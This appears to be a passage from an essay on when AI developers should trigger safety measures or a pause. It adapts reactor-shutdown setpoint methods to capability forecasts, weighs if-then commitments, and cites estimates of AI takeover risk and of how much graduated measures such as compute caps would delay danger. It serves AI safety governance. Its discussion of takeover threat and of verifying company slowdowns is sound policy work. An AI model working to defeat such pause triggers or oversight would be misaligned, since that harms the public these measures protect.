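Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they choose the reading at which a reactor shuts itself down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.105 endorses a method from an instrument standard, ISA-67.04. Engineers start from the analytical limit, the value at which the safety analysis shows that a shutdown would still keep the plant within its safety limits. They set the shutdown to trigger short of that limit, with an allowance for sensor error, calibration error and the drift they expect before the next calibration. They combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as in the example above, and add in full any errors that always run in one direction. The guide's 1999 revision accepts an allowance that covers 95% of the errors with 95% confidence.

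The same steps work for a capability trigger. Growth between tests takes the place of drift between calibrations.

| Step | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Danger threshold | 160 h |
| Leave six months to put safeguards in place | 57 h |
| Allow for errors in level and growth rate, with a 5% chance of being late | 24 h |
| Allow for three months between tests | 12 h |

The trend grows by only three-quarters of a doubling in three months, but the last step subtracts a full doubling in case growth is faster than expected.

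Developers could copy two habits from this practice. The engineers fix the required confidence before they see a reading, so an operator who wants to keep running can't argue for a smaller allowance. They also write down each source of error separately, so if an instrument drifts more than they allowed for, they know which part of the calculation to change.

The comparison also fails because technicians measure drift at every calibration, often on many instruments of the same type, and so learn how large it can be. Nothing comparable limits how fast AI models improve, and the models may help to speed up their own development. The analytical limit also comes from well-tested physics, whereas METR chose its one-month horizon partly by intuition. If danger begins at 80 hours, every figure in the table halves, and the current 10-hour model is already past a trigger that should have been set at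 6 hours.

A reactor also shuts down within seconds, by a mechanism that operators have tested many times, whereas few AI companies have practised a pause. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Alek Westover (2026) compares the situation to driving towards a cliff: a driver who knows where the edge is should still brake early, because the brakes may be slower than expected. If the 6-month lead time in the example has a standard deviation of 2 months, the 19:1 date moves up from month 3.8 to month 2.9.

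### Acting on observed capability or pausing now

Karnofsky proposed a different approach in 2024, which he called if-then commitments. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, then the developer must have specified safeguards in place, and must delay development or deployment if necessary. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen once it does, and no one has to slow down because of a forecast that may be wrong.

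An if-then commitment takes effect when capability reaches a set level. If that level is the danger threshold itself, the developer has no lead time left, so a sensible commitment leaves a margin by using a lower warning level. Choosing that level requires a forecast of capability growth, which the commitment was supposed to avoid. However, the forecast only has to cover the lead time and the gap between tests, which is much easier than predicting the whole path to the threshold.

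Amodei favours a version of this. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a system of checkpoints, in which a model that reaches a certain capability may advance only if the company shows that the model has specific safety properties. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and auditors under commercial pressure would probably approve weak arguments. He also points out that a company can cause harm before it deploys or even builds a dangerous model, for example if thieves take its algorithms, and a checkpoint on finished models would miss this.

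In November 2026, Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. Without that protection, someone could steal a dangerous model during a later pause, which would make it too risky for the developer to keep waiting. He also doubts that companies would learn from their risk assessments in time that something was going wrong.

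His case for stopping now depends as much on the lead time as on the forecast. Suppose it takes a year to secure a company against theft by a state. If superintelligence is less than a year away, which he gives a one-in-three chance, the last safe date has already passed. By the cost-ratio rule, the trigger should therefore already have fired if being late is more than twice as bad as being early. With a lead time of one month, the same forecast would make it much less likely that the last safe date had passed, and his case would be weaker.

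Christiano's forecast may be wrong. In remarks quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he admits that his clearest past mistake was expecting slower progress than occurred. That is a weak reason not to dismiss his new forecast as alarmist, but it doesn't show that he has now corrected by the right amount.

Forecasters who disagree about the date may still fire the trigger at about the same time. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If each spread his probability evenly over the period, the chance of this happening in the next six months would be about 5% for Erdil and at least 12% for Kokotajlo. With a six-month lead time and a 19:1 cost ratio, the firing threshold is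 5%, so Kokotajlo's figure would justify firing now and Erdil's would be almost exactly at the threshold. Erdil would probably put more of his 20% towards the end of the period, which would bring his six-month figure below 5%, and he thinks it is too early to pause. But his 20% is high enough that the disagreement about pausing now depends at least as much on lead times and costs as on dates.

### Whether every trigger fires at once

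A practical problem with this method is that the trigger fires immediately, whatever the latest model can do, if the range of dates is wide and firing late is much worse than firing early. In the example, this happens at a ratio of 19:1 once the standard deviation of the crossing date exceeds about six months. Real data are easily that uncertain. METR's estimates of the doubling time run from 2.9 to 6.5 months, depending on which models it counts. If the developer used half of that spread, 1.8 months, as the standard deviation of the doubling time, the trigger should have fired more than two months ago.

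Firing at 5% also means 19 out of 20 pauses will come too early, typically by more than six months in the example. The public will see these as false alarms. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, responded to Anthropic's delayed training run with "I have heard this song since 2019." A pause also removes the evidence that could justify it, because a developer that stops never learns when its models would have crossed the threshold.

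The best response is to use several measures of different strength, each with its own trigger. Suppose being late does the same harm for every measure, but an unnecessary month of full pause does about 25 times as much harm as an unnecessary month of extra security. Early preparation also reduces the pause's lead time to one month.

| Measure | Cost of a late month to an early month | Lead time | Month to fire |
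|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the model weights | 99:1 | 6 months | 1.2 |
| Limit the use of new models in AI research | 19:1 | 3 months | 6.8 |
| Full pause | 4:1 | 1 month | 11.8 |

Now only the limited measure has to start soon, and the developer can wait for almost a year of new evidence before starting the full pause. More than half of this gain comes from shortening the lead time. With the original six-month lead time, the pause would have to start at month 6.8. Preparing to pause is therefore valuable even if the pause never happens. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reports that about 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in July 2026 asking for the means to slow development later. People who think it is too early to pause can support that request.

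However, graduated measures can replace an early pause only if they delay the danger by enough. At 19:1, the trigger in the first example fires 6.2 months before the median last safe date, so weaker measures would have to delay the danger by a good part of that time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what Anthropic's recent steps and Amodei's proposed law would achieve. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) does the same for a stronger measure, a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies use to improve capabilities.

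| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research |
| 60–90-day wait | 2 months until AI can do all AI research |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

These estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which wants a pause and so has an interest in showing that milder steps are too weak. Lifland also says the ranges around the waiting-period figures are wide, and thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low. But the order of the estimates makes sense. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is continuing small-scale research while it postpones the large training run, so most of the work that leads to better models goes on. The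 company is also moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and related work, which may slow its progress more than the delay.

On these figures, the steps Anthropic has taken cover less than a tenth of the 6.2 months, and the longer waiting period covers about a third. Only the cap covers all of it, but it would require a large cut in work on improving capabilities. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company's accounts, that work takes 64% of the company's computing power, so the company would have to cut it by about three-quarters. Even with the cap, they expect the extra year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use it to agree on something more lasting.

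Graduated measures therefore answer the objection only if they include strong ones and the developer adopts those when the evidence warrants it. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees the appeal of a pace that companies can adjust in both directions, since stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. But he complains that nobody has defined how this would work. A published table of measures, each with its lead time and firing probability, would begin to define it.

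Gradual steps do not automatically restore credibility either. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the postponed training run or will see when it starts. A small slowdown can be even harder to verify than a full stop, because the company keeps working and decides which research counts as safety. Larsen and Dean propose that independent auditors check how each company divides its computing power. Amodei's embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, could check whether the company keeps to a waiting period. Both arrangements take time to set up, so they should be among the first measures triggered.
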